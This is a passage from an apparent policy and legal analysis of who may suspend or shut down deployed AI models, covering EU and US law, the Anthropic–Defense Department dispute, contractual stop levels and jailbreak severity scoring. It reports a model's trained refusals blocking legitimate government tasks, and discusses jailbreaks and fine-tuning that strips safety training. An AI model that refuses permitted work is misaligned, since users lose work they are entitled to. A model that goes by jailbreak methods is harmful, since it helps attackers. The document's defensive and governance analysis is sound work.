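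If the ten days run from when the service knew, the firm must report by 11 March and has five days left. If they run from when the firm knew, it has until 16 March. The phrase "where applicable" in Article 73 leaves some doubt, so the firm should plan for the earlier date. It may send an incomplete report first and add details later. A contract that gave the service 24 hours to pass on the news, and gave the cloud platform a fixed time to supply its logs, would be more useful than one that said "promptly".

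If the letter-drafting product were a medical device, its maker would report only breaches of fundamental-rights law under Article 73, because medical-device law has a separate system for reporting injuries. The firm would need to know both systems, and the hospital's contract should cover both.

Incident rules can also delay a repair. While investigating an incident, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it first tells the authorities. A firm that retrained its model soon after an accident might destroy the evidence. Switching the model off and keeping a copy avoids this, but a firm that rents access to a hosted model may have no copy to keep. If the developer then retires that version, nobody else might be able to run it again.

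### Liability for products that someone can still update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives developers a financial reason to use their control. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

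Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they first sold the product. They cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a safety update, within their control. Under the Directive, a manufacturer has this control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else.

Suppose the software firm sells the letter-drafting product in January 2027. In June it learns that the product has begun to omit allergies from long lists, a fault it could fix with an update. If it does nothing and a patient suffers harm in August, the firm cannot escape liability by proving that the January version worked properly. It therefore has a strong reason to update the product, or to suspend it until the update is ready.

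The developer could be liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component. A developer that hosts the model still controls it and can hardly argue otherwise. One that published the weights two years ago has a stronger argument that the model is outside its control, because it cannot update other people's copies, although it might still be able to offer a new version for download. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

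A firm that fine-tunes a model can become a new manufacturer under the Directive. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others takes on the manufacturer's liability. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm should become a new manufacturer under the Directive exactly when it becomes a new model provider under the AI Act. This would simplify the law, but if courts borrowed the one-third test alone, fine-tuning would hardly ever shift liability for the model, however dangerous the result.

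The point matters more to the developer than to the software firm. The developer wants to know when a customer's changes become the customer's responsibility, while the software firm is a manufacturer in any case because it sells a finished product under its own name.

The Directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but does not compensate businesses for lost revenue. It therefore does not help a hospital that can no longer use a model to write its letters because the developer has stopped it. This gives developers a reason to suspend a doubtful model early, since they could owe patients a great deal if they wait too long but little or nothing to hospitals if they act too soon. Stopping early is good for patients only if hospitals have another safe way to write their letters.

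### Does the EU Data Act limit a stop?

The Data Act, in force since January 2024 and applicable since September 2025, might help the software firm. It has rules on unfair terms between businesses and on switching between cloud services, though neither set mentions model APIs.

The unfair-terms rules cover only terms about access to data, the use of data, and liability or remedies for data-related duties. Within that scope, they presume that a company acts unfairly if it gives itself the right to end a contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. A 30-day termination clause could fall within the rules if it cut the firm off from its stored letters, but probably not if it only ended access to the model, because the firm is buying the model's work and not a supply of data.

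The rules also protect a business only if it tried to negotiate the term and failed. A firm that clicked "accept" without asking for a change may have no claim. A firm could easily email the developer to propose 90 days' notice and keep the refusal as evidence that it tried.

The switching rules are more promising. They apply to a "data processing service", which gives customers on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources that the provider can rapidly scale up or down. A model on Bedrock and hosted fine-tuning both fit that description fairly well. Many model APIs are probably covered, though a court could decide otherwise. A developer could object that API customers buy text and have no control over the computers, but the Act also covers software sold as a service, where customers rarely have that control either.

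If the rules apply, the provider may require at most two months' notice from a customer that wants to switch, and must normally complete the switch within 30 days of the notice period ending. It must keep the service running until then. A customer that gave two months' notice on 14 October 2026, the day OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4.1 mini, would have finished switching by 13 January 2027, one day before the shutdown.

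The provider must also let the customer take its own data and any other digital assets the customer has a right to use. This duty would cover the firm's prompts, training examples and stored letters. It is less certain to cover a fine-tuned adapter, because the developer could object that the file reveals its trade secrets.

These rights allow a customer to leave a provider but not to insist on staying, and they set no minimum notice for a developer that wants to suspend or retire a model. The Act would therefore give little help to a firm that wanted to keep its existing model, although a firm that had already begun to switch could argue that the duty to maintain the service prevents an unjustified suspension.

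### The authority behind the June 2026 order

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, so the order that removed Claude Fable 5 relied on export controls. Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of these powers to restrict a particular frontier model on national-security grounds. The firm does not identify the statute in its note, but it is probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology to foreign countries or people.

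Export controls can apply inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a citizen of another country, the law treats this as an export to that country (a "deemed export"), with exceptions for permanent residents and some refugees. This is how an export order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Whether using an API counts as an export is less clear, since the weights stay on the server. In earlier guidance on cloud computing, the Commerce Department said that letting someone run software remotely was generally a service, not an export of the software. The government could argue that the text a model returns contains controlled technology, such as instructions for exploiting a software flaw, or that the service supports a dangerous use abroad. The first argument is far stronger for cybersecurity work than for clinical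 letters.

Anthropic complied with the order, so no court had to decide. A company challenging a similar order would face a further obstacle, because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. The company could still bring constitutional claims, but those are harder to win.

The order could also create duties for companies further down the supply chain. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company whose products send requests to a controlled model may have to prevent foreign access through those products. It advises companies to look for old model names and automatic routing that might still reach the model, and to record when they cut off access. If one developer had failed to turn off a controlled model, the software firm could not safely have assumed that continued access was lawful.

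An export order is quicker than the Commission's power and requires less of the government. The Commission must find that a developer has apparently broken the AI Act before it can impose urgent measures. The government can issue an export order without accusing the developer of breaking any rule, which leaves the company with nothing to correct and no obvious way to get the model back into use.

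### SB 1047, which never became law

California's legislature approved an explicit shutdown duty in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, and shutting down the model and any derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included plain copies and most fine-tuned versions. A developer would have needed to be able to turn off the software firm's adapter if it hosted it, but a developer that had released the weights would not have had to shut down a copy running on a hospital's own server.

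The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. This would have given distributors, as well as developers, the ability to stop a model. Developers would have had to consider how a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill set no notice period for businesses that relied on a model.

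Under the Californian rule, a modified model would have become a new covered model, with the fine-tuner responsible for it, if the changes used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is 30% of the compute used to train a 10²⁶ FLOP original, close to the Commission's later figure of a third, but only 3% for a 10²⁷ FLOP original. Because the threshold was fixed, it would have become easier to cross as base models grew.

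In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest models and did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. California's SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, but it contains no shutdown requirement.

### What the federal proposals would let government block

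Congress had not passed a law on stopping frontier models by early December 2026, but members had made three major proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article by the news outlet Transformer, explains that each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, provide for model testing, and allow the government to block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

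Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on new releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how quickly models become more capable. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

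Unlike an order to stop a model already in use, a block on a new model would leave the letter-drafting product running, but it could delay the replacement model. Suppose a developer plans to release a successor on 1 March and retire the old model on 1 June, but regulatory approval delays the release by six months. The software firm would lose the old model three months before it could start testing the new one, unless the developer also postponed the retirement.

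## Who should hold the power to stop a deployed model?

When a deployed model is stopped, it is still usually under a contract that developers and cloud platforms wrote. Deployers and public authorities have competing claims to this power, and each group has information or incentives that the others lack.

A hospital can always stop using a product itself. The disagreement is about who may stop others from using it, and who may overrule that decision.

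### The developer and the deployer

A developer can see patterns that none of its customers can. Suppose thieves steal the credentials of 30 software firms and send three odd requests a day through each account. Each firm might ignore its three, but the developer sees 90 requests with similar wording and can block all 30 accounts within minutes. It also knows from its own tests where the model tends to fail, and a fault that one customer finds probably affects others.

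A developer sees text without knowing its purpose, which may be why Anthropic cut off Belo by mistake. Its contracts also cap or exclude its liability, so it bears little of the loss when it makes an error. It may stop small customers too readily to protect its reputation, and tolerate too much from large ones to protect its revenue.

The hospital knows whether its doctors check the letters and what would happen if the letters stopped. If the product occasionally leaves out an allergy, doctors may catch nearly all of these omissions, whereas stopping the product would delay every letter, including those that tell a family doctor to change a patient's medication. Only the hospital can compare these two risks with any accuracy, and it has reason to take both seriously because it answers to its patients for both.

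That argument fails when the deployer is the wrongdoer. A company that uses a model for fraud understands its own use, but its victims are strangers. The deployer's claim to decide is therefore strongest when the possible harm falls on people it already has a duty to protect, and when it can catch errors before they do damage.

### How the power to stop affects investment

Who holds the power also matters because no contract covers every event, and somebody has to decide what happens in the cases it leaves open. The economists Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call the power to decide those cases a residual control right. In their theory, whoever owns an asset holds that right. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to groups of people who depend on several assets.

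In practice, the company that runs the server can usually stop a hosted model. If the contract does not mention a new kind of clinical letter, for example, that company can refuse to run the model for it, and the software firm then has to bargain or sue.

Suppose the firm spends 70 on fine-tuning a model. The product is worth 100 if the firm keeps its access, but only 20 if the developer cuts it off, because the firm can reuse little except its data and test letters. Once the firm has spent the money, the developer threatens a cut-off unless the firm agrees to a new price. An agreement raises the product's value from 20 to 100, a gain of 80, and the two companies split that gain equally:

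Firm's share = 20 + ½ × (100 − 20) = 60

The firm has spent 70 to get 60. If it foresees this, it will not invest, even though the product would have been worth 30 more than it cost. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Now suppose the firm can take the tuned weights elsewhere, which raises its fallback from 20 to 50:

Firm's share = 50 + ½ × (100 − 50) = 75

The firm now makes a profit of 5, so it invests. The developer receives 25 and would have received nothing if the firm had not invested, so in this example the developer gains by giving up some of its power.

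The result depends on several assumptions:

- The firm cannot get its 70 back, and the companies cannot agree on an enforceable price and access terms beforehand.
- Both know what the product is worth, bargaining costs nothing, and they split the gain equally.
- The developer has no costs of its own, gets nothing from the firm if the talks fail, and does not worry about frightening other customers.

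The assumption about reputation is probably the least realistic, since a developer that exploited one fine-tuner would alarm thousands of others. A long contract with a fixed price could also solve the problem without transferring any weights. The example also leaves out safety, a serious omission because a developer cannot recall weights it has handed over.

Too much portability can also deter the developer. Suppose the developer has to spend 28 in advance to support the project. If the firm's fallback is worth 50, the developer would receive 25, a loss of 3, and would refuse to take part. If the fallback is worth 42, the firm would receive 71 and the developer 29, so each would make a profit of 1. Partial protection for the fine-tuner can therefore allow a project to go ahead when neither full independence nor full dependence would.

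*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* models a related bargain, in which one developer charges two competing firms for both fine-tuning and use. The paper is about competition policy and subsidies rather than cut-offs, but it also finds that a firm's expected share of the gains affects its investment. When competition lowers the price of the finished products, the firms earn less from better models and have less reason to pay for fine-tuning.

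In the model, policies that strengthen competition on quality always benefit consumers, but they raise the developer's profits and reduce the fine-tuners' profits. Falling computing costs can have the same effect on profits. A fine-tuner could therefore lose much of its return even if no one threatens to cut it off, and a right to portable weights would only partly protect it.

### Public authorities and duties on developers

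A public authority can consider people outside the supply chain, such as the victims of a fraud, and it has no product to sell. Voters and courts can hold it to account, and the law usually requires it to give reasons. But it tends to know less about the model than the developer and less about the use than the deployer. Its orders can also affect people they don't target. The order that removed Fable 5 in June 2026 was aimed at foreign nationals but in practice cut off everyone.

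An authority can also leave the power to stop a model with a company and regulate how the company uses it. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) compare three ways to deal with the risks that arise when one company modifies another's model. Lawmakers could require fine-tuners, for example, to test modified models for dangerous new capabilities and report incidents. They could instead require the original developer to reduce the risks of modification by building in safeguards or limiting what others may change. Or they could pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and on clarifying how negligence and similar legal claims apply.

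Duties on the original developer will probably be necessary. Rules that cover only the developer's own version of a model can fail if a fine-tuner removes its protections, for instance by overriding its training to refuse requests about chemical weapons. Regulating every fine-tuner directly would be hard because they are numerous, varied and spread around the world, and the rules could heavily burden small firms. Fine-tuners may also lack the access or information they need to find the risks they have created. Large developers generally have the resources to take effective precautions.

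Williams and colleagues do not expect these duties to be enough. A developer cannot foresee every modification, and it may ban harmless ones to protect itself. If its safeguards fail, a regulator with power only over the developer may be unable to step in directly. They therefore also recommend voluntary guidance, and targeted duties for fine-tuners who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

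Their analysis focuses on the EU and UK and covers companies that modify models, so it would apply to the software firm but not to a hospital that uses the product unchanged. The hold-up example also shows a drawback of a legal duty to limit modifications. The duty would give developers a respectable reason to refuse a fine-tuning job, and the firm could not easily tell whether they refused for safety or commercial reasons. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by requiring the developer to give reasons that someone else can check.

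### Sharing the power

If no single party has both the information and the right incentives, two could share the decision. The effect depends on whether either can stop the model alone. Suppose the developer and an outside reviewer each recognise 90% of dangerous uses and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous uses stopped | Harmless uses stopped |
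|---|---|---|
| One party decides | 90% | 2% |
| Either party can stop the use | 99% | About 4% |
| Both must agree to a stop | 81% | 0.04% |

Requiring agreement to stop a model nearly eliminates mistaken stops but lets through almost twice as many dangerous uses as a single decision-maker would. That might be acceptable for a model that writes clinical letters for a doctor to check, but not for one that is helping someone attack a power grid.

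Another reason for caution is that, in Hart and Moore's theory, two people should not both have a veto over the same asset, because each can then hold up the other. If a developer and a hospital both had to approve every continued use of a model, either could demand concessions by threatening to refuse, whereas a single veto would give only one of them that power.

Limiting how long one party can suspend a use on its own avoids part of this problem. The developer could, for example, suspend a use for two days but would need an outside reviewer's agreement to extend the suspension. The hospital would still be harmed by a mistaken two-day stop, but not by one lasting several months.

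### What the Defense Department demanded

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, is an unusual test of these arguments because the department was both a deployer and part of the state. The facts below come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

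US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy for the department barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. The clause would have settled in advance that the department held the residual control rights, since it could have used Claude for anything the law did not forbid, including uses neither side had thought of.

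On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. The government might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

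The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and told its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

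### The arguments on each side

The government's main argument, as Hegseth put it, was that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces operate. He said Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. According to Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If that account is right, the objection is serious, because a commander cannot wait for a supplier to respond.

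Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a narrower case for the government. He argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses. He is with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government.

Anthropic replied that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions but knew better than the department how its models fail. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

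These arguments only partly fit the general positions. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it could not rely on the usual argument for the developer, which is that it sees many customers. Its claim rested on its knowledge of the model. The department knew how the model would be used, but the people most at risk from mass surveillance or a faulty weapon would have been outside its staff. That weakens the case for leaving the decision to the deployer, although the department could answer that, unlike a private company, it is accountable to Congress and the courts.

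### Who could have switched Claude off?

Michael at first told the court that Anthropic would probably alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, because it had no means to access, change or stop a finished model after supplying it to the department or its main contractor. The cloud providers and the department also had to test any new version before it could reach the department's systems. A week later, in a second declaration, Michael dropped the shutdown claim and discussed only the risk of a harmful update.

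Anthropic therefore had a contractual right to forbid certain uses but no technical power to stop them. It could still decide how to train the next model. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, relied on that influence in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had blocked tasks for government users more than once.

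There was little evidence that this would happen in a military operation. The ordinary commercial version of Claude had earlier refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation, but Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. The department could still reasonably worry about later models, because testing before deployment may miss refusals that occur only in rare circumstances.

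### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the results conflict in part.

| Issue | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a 2010 defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
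| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because it stated its restrictions openly and nothing suggested sabotage | Yes, because it could train Claude to refuse tasks the department needed |
| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, because the government acted first | Yes, because prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
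| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The exclusion stands |

Much of the conflict comes from the wording of the two laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 Act also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and that the majority read this phrase as requiring no bad motive. The judges did not dispute the California ruling's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the courts did disagree about why the government acted, which the difference in wording does not explain.

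Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson of the D.C. Circuit dissented, warning that a contractor will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The majority's reading seems very broad. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any developer could presumably meet the definition of a supply chain risk if the department wanted one of those requests answered.

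The California ruling also weakens the claim that a public authority will follow procedure. Section 3252 required the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that he had considered any. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote the four-page assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded in court that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

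Courts corrected some of this fairly quickly. The California court suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after the first announcements. A customer suspended by a developer has few options that work as quickly. But that court could not suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, and the appeals court refused to do so in April.

### When a customer is also the state

Nobody in the case disputed that the department could choose another supplier. The California court distinguished that contractual power from the sovereign power the government used to tell other companies what to do. A hospital that disliked a developer's restrictions could switch suppliers but could not order the developer's other customers to do the same.

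In the terms of the hold-up example, the threat worsened Anthropic's fallback. Refusing the clause would otherwise have put at risk an agreement worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic estimated that with the threat it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. A government that can make such a threat has far more bargaining power than an ordinary deployer, whatever the merits of its position on military AI.

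The measures also affected companies that had no part in the dispute and had broken no rule. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members were having to rebuild products for the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive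 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Until then, contractors have to follow the exclusion. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to look for both direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology, and to check carefully what they certify to customers. If the software firm in the example chain sold its Claude-based product to a military hospital under a department contract, it would have to use another model there. It could keep Claude for its civilian hospitals, but would then have to fine-tune and test two models.

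## How can a stop be designed and enforced along the chain?

Several parties can share the power to stop a model only if their contracts specify who does what, and by when. Most current terms don't specify this. Anthropic's suspension clause, for example, applies to both an attack on its service and a rise in its costs, and sets no minimum notice for either.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, proposed a more graduated approach, in which a developer can restrict particular users, limit how often they use the model, remove a capability, forbid a use, or shut the model down. They borrowed much of their method from cybersecurity teams, which plan for break-ins before they happen. They advised developers to set thresholds in advance, write these measures into contracts with downstream users, and agree on backup arrangements for safety-critical work. They did not recommend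 who should have the authority to decide. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) took up their list and stressed that the measures need thresholds and continuous logging.

### Levels of stop for the example chain

The table below applies this idea to the developer, cloud platform, software firm and hospital. The numbers are starting points for negotiation and do not describe industry practice.

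| Term | Planned stop | Level 1: minor | Level 2: serious | Level 3: urgent | Level 4: emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer retires a model version | A user breaks a rule without urgent danger | The product makes errors that could hurt patients | Someone is misusing an account | The model could cause severe harm outside the chain, or the law requires a stop |
| Evidence | None | Records of specific requests | Two faulty letters that a clinician has checked | Reasonable suspicion from logs, which a person reviews within 24 hours | A second team reproduces the failure, or an authority issues a written order |
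| Widest scope | One model | One user | One use | One customer | One model |
| Notice | 90 days to the hospital | 14 days to fix the breach | Up to 72 hours | None, but reasons within 24 hours | 24 hours for the whole chain, or less if the law requires |
| Who must act | Every link passes on the notice | Hospital | Software firm | Software firm, or the cloud if the firm does nothing for an hour | Every link |
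| Appeal | Request for more time | To the firm, before the stop | To an outside reviewer, during the notice period | To the reviewer, who decides within two days | To the reviewer after the stop, or to a court against an order |
| Restoring service | The hospital approves a replacement | The user corrects the practice | The fix passes a test on 3,000 letters | The firm replaces stolen credentials or removes the offender | The fix passes an outside test, or the authority lifts its order |

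The level sets how fast the stop happens and how broad it may be. A narrower stop is better if it ends the danger. For example, if a thief steals one doctor's password, the firm should act at once, but closing that doctor's login may be enough.

Level 3 requires only suspicion because waiting for proof could let a thief continue for days, and a reviewer can reverse a mistake within two days. Level 4 requires more than suspicion because a mistake would cut off every customer.

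The hospital can always stop using the product sooner. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, it may have to do so regardless of its contract. The 72 hours at level 2 mainly help the other 39 hospitals, which can check allergies by hand until the firm blocks the affected letters.

O'Brien and colleagues give Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the line pause production, as an example of shared authority. Similarly, a hospital could let any clinician pause the product on their own ward. Restarting usually involves more people. When a participant fell ill in a COVID-19 vaccine trial, either the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial, but the board then investigated and regulators reviewed its advice. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. If every restart took that long, clinicians would hesitate to pause the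 product, so only level 4 requires an outside test.

A small software firm probably could not persuade a large developer to sign all of these terms. It could still put levels 1 and 2 into its contracts with hospitals, because it can carry out those stops itself. A cloud platform, a large hospital group or a regulator would have to bargain for the terms for levels 3 and 4.

### A planned stop counts back from the hospital

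If the software firm promises the hospital 90 days' notice, and the cloud platform and the firm each take five days to pass a notice on, the developer has to give 100 days' notice. If the model will stop on 30 June, the hospital must hear by 1 April and the developer must announce the date by 22 March.

The contracts should count the 90 days from the day the hospital receives the notice. Otherwise, if the cloud takes 12 days instead of five to forward it, the hospital would lose a week. The developer could keep the model running for an extra week, or the cloud could compensate the hospital.

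However, 100 days only buys a warning. In the earlier example, the firm needed 56 days to choose, train and test a replacement, and the hospital then needed 90 days to approve it. Adding five days for the cloud to pass on the notice gives:

5 + 56 + 90 = 151 days

To avoid a gap in service, the developer would therefore have to give about five months' notice.

### An emergency stop needs one clock

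If an emergency stop must be completed within 24 hours after the developer confirms the danger, a workable division is four hours for the developer, eight for the cloud platform, and 12 for the software firm and hospital together.

| Hours after confirmation | Who acts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Developer | Choose the scope, instruct the cloud and alert every link |
| 4 to 12 | Cloud platform | Block the model on every route and report back |
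| 12 to 24 | Software firm and hospital | Close the product or move to the backup, then confirm |

The first two allowances look realistic. In June 2026, Anthropic and AWS both posted notices within about four hours of the government's order. No comparable public record shows how quickly a hospital could react.

The clock should start once and run for the whole chain. If each company's time started only when it received the message, a developer that took ten hours instead of four would delay the end of the stop from hour 24 to hour 30. With a fixed end at hour 24, the same delay would cut the last 12 hours to six, which creates a different danger. Alerting everyone at once reduces the problem, because a firm alerted at hour 4 has 20 hours to prepare.

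The model contract by Bridge and colleagues requires the supplier to report an AI security incident, such as stolen weights, within 24 hours of discovering it. This deadline does not cover a decision to stop the model, and it would be too slow for that purpose. Three companies that each took 24 hours to pass a message down the chain would need three days. Under the contract's fallback wording, which allows 72 hours from confirmation, they could take nine days.

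### Can four scores decide when to stop a model?

Level 4 needs a threshold that companies and governments both recognise. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June 2026, it proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks (techniques that get past a model's safeguards).

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far beyond existing tools does it take an attacker? | Widely available tools do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
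| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help? | One narrow target | Many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can someone obtain it? | Only with specialist knowledge | It is already online |

In a fuller draft, Anthropic added the scores together to place each jailbreak on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 whatever its other scores, and reviewers may raise a result but not lower it.

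The latest framework for grading jailbreaks comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum's version 1.0 scores four similar criteria from zero to three. It gives capability gain the most weight and uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the system until then, so a contract signed now should not depend on it.

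The Amazon report gives some idea of how the criteria would work. In Anthropic's tests, all eight comparison models could produce the report's one exploit demonstration. On those results, the jailbreak added no capability and would rate CJS-0, so Fable 5 would have kept running under a contract using this threshold. Different comparison tools might have produced a different score, so an outside reviewer should choose them before any dispute begins.

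The talking teddy bear Kumma would also have scored very low, because it gave an attacker nothing new, yet OpenAI had good reason to suspend its maker. A letter that leaves out an allergy involves no attacker. The criteria can help decide whether misuse warrants a level 4 stop, mainly in cybersecurity, but levels 1 to 3 need other evidence.

A jailbreak's score also changes with what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is useful for decisions about restoring service, since a developer has less reason to withhold an ability that everyone else offers. However, a careless competitor could lower the scores for jailbreaks of every other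 developer's models by releasing a powerful model with few safeguards.

Adding scores together can hide an important difference. Suppose each criterion runs from zero to three and all count equally:

| Jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, known to one trusted researcher | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Weak, fairly easy to find and use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

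The totals match, but the powerful jailbreak's total would rise to nine as soon as someone published it. The developer should prepare a fix and a stop before that happens. When it warns others in the supply chain, it should tell them the level and scope but not the technique, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

None of the three versions, as published so far, ties a score to a shutdown. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one actively damaging power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations, which could include a new filter, as soon as it confirms the severity. In the clause set, a CJS-4 jailbreak with no quick fix could trigger level 4, a CJS-3 jailbreak could lead to blocking the affected use, and the model could keep running during repairs for anything lower.

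The evidence also has to reach someone who can score it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports that developers often provide no clear way to send a jailbreak report to the right team, and that its authors had to approach people they knew. Anthropic has since opened a channel for cybersecurity reports and plans to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. A nurse or software engineer who finds a problem also needs a named contact at the next link in the chain.

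### A suspension that has to end

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's purchasing rules, offers a precedent for limiting how long a stop can last. *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* (1989) is a standard FAR clause that lets a government contracting officer halt all or part of a contractor's work. The officer must issue the order in writing and identify it as a stop-work order under the clause. The contractor must comply immediately and limit costs during the stoppage.

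Within 90 days, the officer must cancel the order or terminate the work, unless the two sides agree to extend the period. If the order is cancelled or expires, the contractor resumes work. It can then get a higher price or a later deadline if the stop raised its costs or delayed it, but it must normally claim within 30 days of the stoppage ending. If the government terminates the work for default, the contractor can still recover reasonable costs that resulted from the order.

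An AI suspension could copy much of this. A developer that suspended the software firm on 12 June would have to restore access or begin termination by 10 September. Ninety days is far too long for a hospital, but the FAR clause allows a shorter period. In the clause set, a level 3 suspension could lapse after two days unless the outside reviewer extended it, and any extension would be limited to 14 days.

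The comparison is weaker on money. Under the FAR clause, the customer orders the stop and compensates its supplier. In the AI chain the supplier stops the customer, and a developer would resist paying for every suspension that turned out to be unnecessary. It might agree to reduce the firm's minimum spending commitment instead. For a commitment of $120,000 a year and a stop of 19 days, the reduction would be:

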